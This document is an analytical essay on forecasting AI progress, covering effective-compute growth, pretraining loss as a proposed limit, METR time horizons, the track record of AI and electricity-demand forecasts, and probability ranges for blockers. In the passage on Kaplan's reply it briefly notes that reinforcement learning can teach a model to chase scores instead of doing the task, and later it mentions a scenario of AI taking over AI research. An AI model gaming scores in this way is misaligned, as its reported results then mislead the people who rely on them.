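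Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Nobody predicted the earlier ones either, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. People matched abilities to losses only after the models existed.

The loss has recently been falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. At the new rate, the loss would go from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in about half a year. The rate can't last, because it would take the loss to zero in about five years, which would require perfectly predictable code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the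 bend in the curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the measurement.

Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit on AI development in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply published on December 4. Loss depends only on pretraining, but developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning afterwards. IT之家's Chinese report on the reply, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

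| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 are more capable, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure once it mattered. A limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

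According to the same reply, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP of physical compute to train, and many took far less. xAI had already used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. The size of the largest training run is therefore a weak guide to how capable the models on sale will be.

### Comparing it with past jumps

The easiest way to picture a 10,000-fold increase is to compare GPT-2 with GPT-4, since physical compute grew by that much between them. Anyone who had seen only GPT-2 would have struggled to imagine GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

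But algorithms also improved in the four years between the two models. If they improved threefold a year, they would have added a factor of 81, bringing the total increase in effective compute to about 800,000-fold. The 10,000-fold increase DeepMind forecasts is only about two-thirds as large, measured in orders of magnitude.

MMLU scores can't rise by the same amount again, however much models improve. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. That left GPT-4's successors only about seven points to gain.

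The years since ChatGPT are a closer comparison. If effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, it has already grown about 10,000-fold since late 2022. That increase took AI from a chatbot that often failed at arithmetic to agents that do hours of programming and prove new theorems. The 10,000-fold figure comes from an assumed growth rate, not a measurement, and the next 10,000-fold increase may not bring as much. But the comparison makes it hard to believe that another such increase would change little.

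### Extrapolating benchmarks

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, projects that developers will train the largest models of 2030 with 1,000 times the physical compute of the largest in 2025. It then extends the trend on each benchmark where models have started to make progress. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, scores had been rising by about 14 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Four such increases, a 10,000-fold increase in all, would add 56 points, enough to take a model from 40% to nearly the maximum.

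These forecasts cover only abilities that existing benchmarks measure, and there is no trend to extend on a benchmark where every model still scores at the level of guessing. Training compute explains less than half of the variation in GPQA scores among models. Epoch AI says benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, so it presents its projections as a minimum and declines to predict when AI will match people at every kind of mental work.

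On those terms, Epoch AI expected models to solve SWE-bench, a set of well-defined software problems, in 2026, and challenging mathematics tests such as FrontierMath as early as 2027. It expected them to answer open-ended questions about biology by 2030. It thought AI could plausibly prove a substantive new theorem without help before 2030, though AI had shown no progress on this yet.

AI was proving such theorems by late 2026. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. They also mention a port of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, to another programming language in under two weeks. The minimum was a good description of what would improve, but it was too cautious about mathematics, where the important change came in an ability that had no trend line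 in 2025. (How well other forecasts did is a larger question.)

### Capability indices

On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. A 10,000-fold increase is 9.2 such units, so

0.168 × 9.2 ≈ 1.5

The best models have gained about 0.6 a year on this scale, a gain that Epoch AI compares to the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would produce a gain about two and a half times as large.

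That is less than four years of recent progress. Capability growth of 0.6 a year would require effective compute to grow about 35-fold a year, well above the DeepMind rate. Either effective compute has been growing faster than tenfold a year, or the value of 0.168, which comes from a handful of Llama models, is too low. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived.

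An index is useful for ranking models and spotting changes in the pace of progress, but its points have no natural meaning. As with IQ, the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model behind the scale. We can't tell from a gain of 1.5 whether a system can run a laboratory or manage a company.

### The length of tasks

Time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, are easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's success rate against those times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who do them know little about the project beforehand, so a professional who knows the code well would often be much quicker.

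METR's old tasks were too short to measure models reliably beyond 16 hours. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

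Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how this trend might depend on computing. They assume that the time horizon Y depends in some way on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. They also assume that growth in the computing used for experiments sets the pace of algorithmic progress. Time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and under these assumptions that implies a power law with a constant exponent γ. The growth rates then add:

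growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, everything on the right grows in proportion to physical compute. Halving the growth in physical compute then halves the growth in the time horizon.

To test the power law, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. One shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each developer had balanced model size against the amount of training text. The line flattened slightly at the top. They don't consider the evidence from two families decisive.

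They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's computing for research and training grew at almost the same rate as its models' time horizons, which doubled every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute multiplies these two gains, so the time horizon grew roughly as the square root of effective compute. If that relationship held, a 10,000-fold increase would lengthen the tasks models can complete about 100-fold.

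The table starts from a working week of 40 hours and counts 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Assumption | Growth in four years | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Length keeps doubling every 3.6 months | 10,000-fold | 200 working years |
| Length doubles every 7 months, as in 2019 to 2025 | 120-fold | just over 2 working years |
| Length grows with physical compute, at 1.9-fold a year | 13-fold | 3 months |

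The last row uses the growth in physical compute that the planned power supply allows. The first row is hard to interpret because no single person does 200 years of work and METR has no tasks that long to test models on.

Recent growth has been faster than the relationship from 2018 to 2025 predicts. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, while OpenAI's computing has grown about fourfold. The faster growth may be because AI is speeding up research, which the formula assumes doesn't happen, or because reinforcement learning works especially well on automatically scored tasks, which METR mostly uses.

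Evidence from real work suggests that the second explanation matters. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Benchmark trends would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, so at the benchmark's pace, agents doing real work would reach the predicted task length in a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing.

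Judgment is also harder to train than coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Inside OpenAI, agents completed 69% of communication tasks between August and October but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Describing AI ability with a single task length leaves out these differences between types of task.

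### More copies, faster copies or better ones

A developer with more effective compute has to divide it among running more copies of an AI, running them faster and making them more capable. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that, under one reasonable division, each tenfold increase provides 3 times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, and improves their rank among human professionals 20-fold.

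| Effective compute | Copies | Speed | Improvement in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 times | 1.25 times | 20-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 27 times | 2.0 times | 8,000-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 81 times | 2.4 times | 160,000-fold |

Together, the copies and the speed allow about 200 times as much work. The improvement in rank would take an AI from the level of the 160,000th best software engineer to the level of the best. An AI that started at the level of the 10th best would surpass the best engineer with most of the improvement still to come. To picture its final level, Greenblatt suggests imagining the best engineer from many Earths, in this case 16,000.

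Greenblatt prefers to measure quality in standard deviations, which measure how far a person is from the average of a group. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations, so a 10,000-fold increase adds about 4.8. The best person in a profession of two million is about 5 standard deviations above the average. An AI that started at that level would end at almost 10, while human ability probably can't go beyond 7 to 9.

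The evidence for these numbers is thin. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on a set of human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Data from the training of AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, suggest an improvement of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. Whether ability is measured by rank or in standard deviations matters little for an AI of average human ability, but it matters a great deal beyond the human range, where nobody can check either measure.

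Greenblatt was describing AI that already matches top researchers and then improves through better software. Until AI reaches that level, the rank figures don't apply to tasks it can't do at all. For example, if an AI has no useful judgment about which experiments to run, we can't describe the improvement it needs as a rise of 160,000 places.

### New abilities and cheaper old ones

Genewein and colleagues argue that even if AI gains no new abilities and nobody spends more on chips, better hardware and more efficient algorithms should lower the computing cost of a fixed task at least 4-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $4 after four years. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million after four years and just under $1,000 after ten. Prices for a fixed benchmark score have lately been falling faster than this.

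If spending also grew 2.5-fold a year, as in their forecast, the world could buy 39 times as much computing at 256 times the value:

39 × 256 ≈ 10,000

At its simplest, a 10,000-fold increase means doing 10,000 times as much of what AI does now. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's models can do to become a commodity, a standardized product sold by several suppliers. Almost anyone could afford runs like those that now produce new proofs or port large software projects. This is the most secure part of the forecast because it relies on abilities that already exist.

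With more compute, a model can sometimes solve problems it usually fails by making many attempts. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 300 attempts will solve it about 95% of the time, as long as the attempts are independent and someone can recognize a correct answer. This works well for a proof or a piece of code but not for a business plan, because nobody can tell which of the 300 versions is good.

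Costs for users may fall more slowly than calculated. Customers might insist on newer models that need far more computing power. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders would both use as much AI as they could afford, so cheaper AI could increase spending without making anyone safer. Developers may also keep much of the new computing power for their own research.

### Why the effect could be smaller

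Each of these conversions could overstate the practical effect if returns diminish. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase. In the second case, the last of the four tenfold increases adds only as much ability as the first but takes about 1,000 times as much additional effective compute.

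Improving a model through reinforcement learning can take very large increases in compute. In published graphs for an early reasoning model, 100 times as much inference compute raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised scores only half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so the same gain from reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much. Developers could make such increases while this kind of training was a small part of their budget, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up most of their chips.

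Further gains in ability may also stop being useful. Redwood Research points out that in some fields, a worker far better than the best human might achieve little more than the best human does. AI research doesn't look like one of those fields, because its best researchers are much more productive than the average, but that pattern may not continue above the human range.

Others accept that AI will improve but expect companies to adopt it slowly. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's tests won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A company that has to check everything an agent produces saves much less than the benchmark score suggests. On this view, AI could resemble the internet or the smartphone, with large effects that arrive slowly enough for people to adapt.

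Epoch AI says that people have adopted AI faster than any earlier technology. It expects early gains in work done entirely on computers, such as software and mathematics, but is much more cautious about work in the physical world. Clinical trials take years no matter how quickly a model designs a molecule, and any drug that regulators approve by 2030 is probably already in development.

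## How good have forecasts of AI progress and electricity demand been?

In 2024 and 2025, many people made forecasts of AI progress with specific numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to judge them. Most expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. Forecasts of electricity demand have a much longer record and have usually been too high, because utilities repeatedly planned for customers who never came.

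### Forecasts of what AI could do

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

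Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most forecasters expected lower scores. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%.

The biggest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

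Another group did much better. Epoch AI scored 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table combines their median forecasts with some from Todd's review.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40% | 40.7% |
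| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 82% |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
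| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The AI Digest respondents accurately predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. Most of the LEAP panel, asked months afterward about a date one year later, predicted a lower score. Underestimating AI was therefore common but not universal, even on the same test. However, the AI Digest respondents expected AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did.

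Todd blames two mistakes. First, Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Second, Todd thought about benchmark scores in percentage points rather than odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Odds work better because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 10% to 20%.

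FrontierMath illustrates both mistakes. The best score was 2% in late 2024, just before OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%. From that 2% starting point, the odds of a right answer grew 34-fold by the end of 2025. Nine more months of growth at that rate would have brought the score to 91%, close to the actual 94%. A forecaster who treated o3 as a one-time jump and measured from 24% would have predicted 55%.

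### How much 18 months can prove

Todd made five formal forecasts that have resolved or nearly so. Three were within the stated range, and the other two were much too low. This is a small sample, and the errors aren't independent, because reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks at the same time. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of r, they are worth about

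n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, five forecasts are worth about 1.3. The results are good evidence that forecasters missed one acceleration, but weak evidence that they will always be too slow.

Older forecasts have a mixed record. In one survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts about right overall. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much effective compute human-level AI would need and when developers would have it. Cotra was right that growing compute would drive progress, but the forecast date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late.

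Famous predictions have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions. One miss was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its score is weak evidence about ordinary forecasters. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

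Even specialists can change their minds quickly. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

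Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's newly published findings on Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speedup by November below 4%. METR's estimate is very uncertain, so the size of this change reflects poor measurement as well as fast progress.

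### Forecasts of chips and training runs

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Most of the estimates in the right-hand column are from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
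| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | 3-fold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million if sales grow 2.5-fold |
| Growth of the leading company's compute | 3.4-fold a year | about 4-fold a year at OpenAI |
| Spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP (largest known) |

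Dean's forecast for the total stock was good, partly because he overestimated the starting point and underestimated the growth, and these errors offset each other. He started from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock then tripled to 20 million, which implies a starting stock of about 6.7 million. To reach 100 million by the end of 2027, the stock now has to grow 2.24-fold a year, which is slower than recent sales growth.

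Some of the reasoning behind the total was wrong. Dean correctly expected packaging and memory to limit production, but thought a shortage of advanced logic wafers was very unlikely before 2028. By 2026, those wafers were among the scarcest parts. Annual spending reached about $1 trillion roughly a year earlier than forecast, while the number of chips was only somewhat higher than forecast, so each unit of computing seems to have cost more than Dean expected.

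The largest known training run has grown much more slowly than in the scenario. Dean assumed that the leading company would keep using 40% of its compute for training through 2026, mostly on one ever-larger model. OpenAI's earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times as large as the last, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But OpenAI departed from that pattern with GPT-5, after GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed people. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, although they were very unsure.

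Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast of fourfold annual growth in training compute is harder to score. The largest runs of mid-2024 used about 5e25 FLOP, so fourfold growth gives 2e26 a year later. Grok 4 exceeded that, using 5e26. The same trend reaches 1.6e27 in December 2026, and no developer has disclosed a run of that size. If Grok 4 were still the largest, growth since mid-2024 would be 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI gives an average of fivefold a year since 2020, but growth may have slowed recently, and developers no longer publish the compute figures that would show whether it has.

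Growth in the total stock has slowed too. It averaged about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, but was 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which is still faster than Dean expected.

### RAND's forecast of AI power demand

RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (January 2025) extrapolated growth in chip supply to estimate that AI data centers worldwide might need 10 GW more power in 2025 and 68 GW in total by 2027. It also extrapolated growth in training runs to estimate that one site might need 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030.

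The worldwide forecast of 68 GW by the end of 2027 now looks low, if anything. Epoch AI estimates that demand was 30 GW at the end of 2025, so it has to grow only 1.5-fold a year to reach 68 GW. If chip supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.34-fold, demand would pass 100 GW. But these figures are for the power that purchased chips would need, which may be more than working sites can supply. The 93 purpose-built AI sites that the IEA tracks had 17 GW of capacity in September 2026, so 68 GW of running capacity by the end of 2027 is not certain.

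The definition of power demand matters as much here as its growth. Dean forecast 15 GW for the end of 2025, half of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power of 12 GW by 2.5 to account for overhead. Dean multiplied rated power by only about 1.4 to 1.7, which would put the same chips at 17 to 20 GW and make the forecast only slightly low. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave a figure of over 10 GW in January, which is consistent with the power of the chips alone.

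RAND's forecasts for single sites were too low in the near term and are probably too high for 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site had passed 1 GW by November 2026, more than a year earlier than RAND forecast. But the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking will have only 2.3 GW when Microsoft completes it in 2028, far below the 8 GW RAND forecast for 2030. A company could still build an 8 GW site by 2030, since the record site size would have to grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

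Forecast dates for specific data centers tend to be too early, even when construction has started. Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025) used satellite images and permits to predict when five American sites would pass 1 GW, including cooling. By November 2026, three almost certainly had. One of these, Stargate Abilene, was expected to pass 1 GW in July but still had only about 0.9 GW in mid-September. Meta's Prometheus, due in May, and Microsoft's Fayetteville site, due in March, may still not have reached 1 GW.

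### When the internet was going to use half the electricity

In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, and that the economy therefore needed many more coal plants. Senior officials believed it. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) uses this episode as a warning about AI. Lovins is an energy analyst who co-founded RMI, a research group that promotes efficiency and renewable energy.

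Data centers used 1.9% of American electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023. Including other computers and phones would not bring the share close to half. The forecast failed mainly because computing became more efficient. In the years to 2018, the work done by the world's data centers grew 6.5-fold while their electricity use rose only 6%, so each unit of work needed about a sixth as much electricity as before.

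Forecasters also treated a brief spike as a trend. Internet traffic roughly doubled each year for much of the 1990s, but at a few points in 1995 and 1996 it doubled in 100 days. People came to quote the faster rate. Over three years, doubling every year gives 8-fold growth, while doubling every 100 days gives about 2,000-fold. Telecom companies expanded their fiber networks tenfold between 1996 and 2000, and 97% of the fiber was unused in 2002.

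Power companies made a similar mistake, expecting rapid growth in demand from computers and from the wider economy. Between 1997 and 2003, they ordered more than 225 GW of new American generating capacity. Most of it wasn't needed at the time, and demand took one or two decades to catch up. The coal industry stood to gain from its claim, and many utilities still earn a return on what they build, so they can profit from a high forecast even if it is wrong.

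The overestimates continued after the internet boom. An RMI review cited by Lovins found that from 2006 to 2023, American utilities overestimated demand by an average of 8% five years ahead and 17% ten years ahead.

### Is AI repeating the pattern?

Lovins argues that forecasts of electricity demand are too high. In January 2021, utilities forecast that American electricity use would grow 7% from 2023 to 2035. By December 2024 their forecast had risen to 20%, although actual use fell in 2023 and rose only about 2% in 2024. Requesting power is usually free, so even landowners apply, hoping to sell their land to a data center company. AEP, a large utility, had reportedly received requests for 80 to 90 GW, but a former Microsoft energy executive thought only 15 GW of that was real.

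The Texas queue supports this part of the argument. It grew from 99 GW in February 2025 to 474 GW in 2026, and the grid operator put only about a seventh of the 474 GW in the top tier of its first study.

Lovins also expects the energy needed for each AI answer to fall by about 75% a year, a fourfold gain in efficiency. That is plausible, since a 1.34-fold yearly improvement in chips and a threefold improvement in algorithms together give a fourfold gain. But so far AI work has grown faster. Before 2018, a sixfold gain in efficiency kept electricity use flat while work grew 6.5-fold. AI's physical compute now grows that much in about two years, and in that time chips become only 1.8 times as efficient. Better algorithms don't reduce power use if companies keep running the same chips at full load to do more work.

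Data centers are already using more electricity, too. Lovins put the average power use of the world's data centers at 41 GW in 2023, and the IEA's figure for 2025 comes to 55 GW. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, which suggests that the chips are in demand. But the extra 14 GW is less than half a percent of the world's electricity use, so Lovins is right that data centers have changed national totals much less than they have changed forecasts. Full-year American figures for 2026, the most direct test so far, are not out yet.

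The 2026 evidence therefore supports Lovins on requests for power but not on AI computing itself. An overbuild is possible even if demand stays strong to 2030. A gas plant takes 20 to 30 years to pay for itself, and the company that needs it for a data center may leave, go bankrupt or find a cheaper supply long before then.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Forecasters who underestimate progress in algorithms and chips will predict AI that is less capable than it turns out to be. The same mistake can also make them overestimate electricity demand, if they estimate how much computing people will want and assume that each task will keep needing nearly as much electricity.

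RAND and Dean avoided this by starting from the supply of chips. A chip at full load draws the same power whether its software is good or bad, so they didn't need to predict algorithms to estimate power. Their forecasts for all AI computing have so far been too low or about right. The overestimates came from forecasts based on demand for computing, economic growth or customers' requests.

Mytton (2026) points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that today's estimates still use different methods. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, works from equipment shipments, and the IEA has extended that method to the world. EPRI's 2026 scenarios start from existing and announced construction projects, so they depend on how many projects EPRI assumes will be completed.

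AI models have recently improved much faster than forecasters expected, which is a reason to take fast progress by 2030 seriously, especially over the next year or two. But these errors largely come from one acceleration that forecasters now know about, so they don't justify adding a fixed correction to every forecast. They also don't show whether physical compute will grow 123-fold, because the largest known training run hardly grew over the same period.

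The record of electricity demand forecasts gives good reason to discount requests for grid connections, but little reason to discount chips that companies have ordered or buildings that are nearly finished. Utilities have overestimated demand ten years ahead by an average of 17%. Applied to average American generation, that error would be about 80 GW, nearly as much as the IEA expects data centers worldwide to add for AI by 2030.

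National averages are less useful to a single utility. According to Lovins, five companies accounted for 80% of the growth in data center demand that Dominion Energy projected in Virginia. If one of them changed its plans, Dominion's forecast could be wrong by much more than the national average.

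## How can the uncertainty be put into probabilities and scenarios?

Forecasters have missed both AI progress and electricity demand by wide margins, so a forecast such as a 10,000-fold increase needs a range. Its width depends on how errors in the yearly growth rate build up over four years.

### How errors in a growth rate multiply

Suppose a forecaster expects effective compute to grow tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 5-fold and 20-fold. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about algorithms. If the forecaster's estimates could be off by a factor of 2 either way for algorithms, 1.4 for spending and 1.1 for hardware, and these errors were independent, the estimate of overall growth could be off by a factor of about 2.2. Genewein and colleagues also expect uncertainty about the three factors to compound, and they consider tenfold a year to be at the low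 end of published estimates.

If the rate is wrong by the same factor every year, the four-year range runs from 625 (5⁴) to 160,000 (20⁴). If each year's error is independent of the others, high years partly cancel low ones. The errors then grow with the square root of the number of years, so after four years the total could be off by a factor of 2² either way instead of 2⁴, which narrows the range to 2,500 to 40,000.

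These figures are based on an assumed lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve. This is a natural choice for a quantity that grows by repeated multiplication. The median is 10,000 in every row of the table.

| Correlation between yearly errors | 80% range after four years | Mean | Chance of ending between 5,000 and 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2,500 to 40,000 | 18,000 | 48% |
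| 0.5 | 1,100 to 90,000 | 43,000 | 31% |
| 1 (the same every year) | 625 to 160,000 | 104,000 | 25% |

The mean is far above the median because growth can exceed 10,000 by much more than it can fall short. In the bottom row, the top tenth of outcomes accounts for about 80% of the mean, and growth has only a 14% chance of reaching the mean.

The bottom row is probably closer to the truth. A late factory or a six-week pause mainly affects one year, but a forecaster who has misjudged how fast algorithms improve will usually be wrong in the same direction every year.

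A company that builds for exactly 10,000-fold growth therefore has about a one in four chance of being right within a factor of two. Planning for the mean would be worse, since growth has a six in seven chance of falling short of it. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential growth the mean or median may not be very informative for decisions. In this example, the mean mostly reflects a few extreme outcomes, but making them more extreme would not change the median.

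### Adding the blockers

The range of 5-fold to 20-fold has to describe growth without blockers such as power shortages. If the range already allows for them, adding them separately counts them twice.

Take five blockers: shortages of power, chips, money and data, and a decision to slow down. Suppose each has a 10% chance of occurring by the end of 2030. If they are independent, the chance of meeting none of them is

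0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

If all five blockers have a single cause, they either all happen or none does, and the chance of meeting none is 90%. The forecaster's estimate for each blocker is 10% in both cases. The result also depends on the period that the 10% covers. If it were the chance for each year, and the five blockers were independent, the chance of four years without any blocker would be only 12%.

Real blockers share some causes, the clearest of which is disappointing revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI companies might sharply reduce their investment if it fails to earn enough, which would slow the growth of training runs. Memory makers and utilities would then have less reason to expand, so a funding shortfall in 2028 could lead to shortages of chips and power by 2030. A war that disrupted chip manufacturing could also frighten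 investors. A serious AI accident could lead governments to halt training and local officials to refuse permits for data centers.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crash that causes all five blockers, and enough separate risk to raise each blocker's total probability to 10%. The chance that none occurs is then about 72%.

Some blockers also make others less likely. If money runs out early, companies may never build enough to use up the power supply. In the extreme case where no two of the five can happen together, the chance that none happens falls to 50%.

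### Growth can miss 10,000 without a blocker

Genewein and colleagues write that continued progress without major blockers would imply 10,000-fold growth. But avoiding blockers and reaching 10,000 are different events. In the distribution above, growth has only a 50% chance of reaching 10,000 even if nothing blocks it. If that chance drops to 10% when at least one blocker occurs, five independent blockers give

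0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.1 ≈ 34%

If all five blockers share one cause, and growth can't reach 10,000 when they strike together, the result is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

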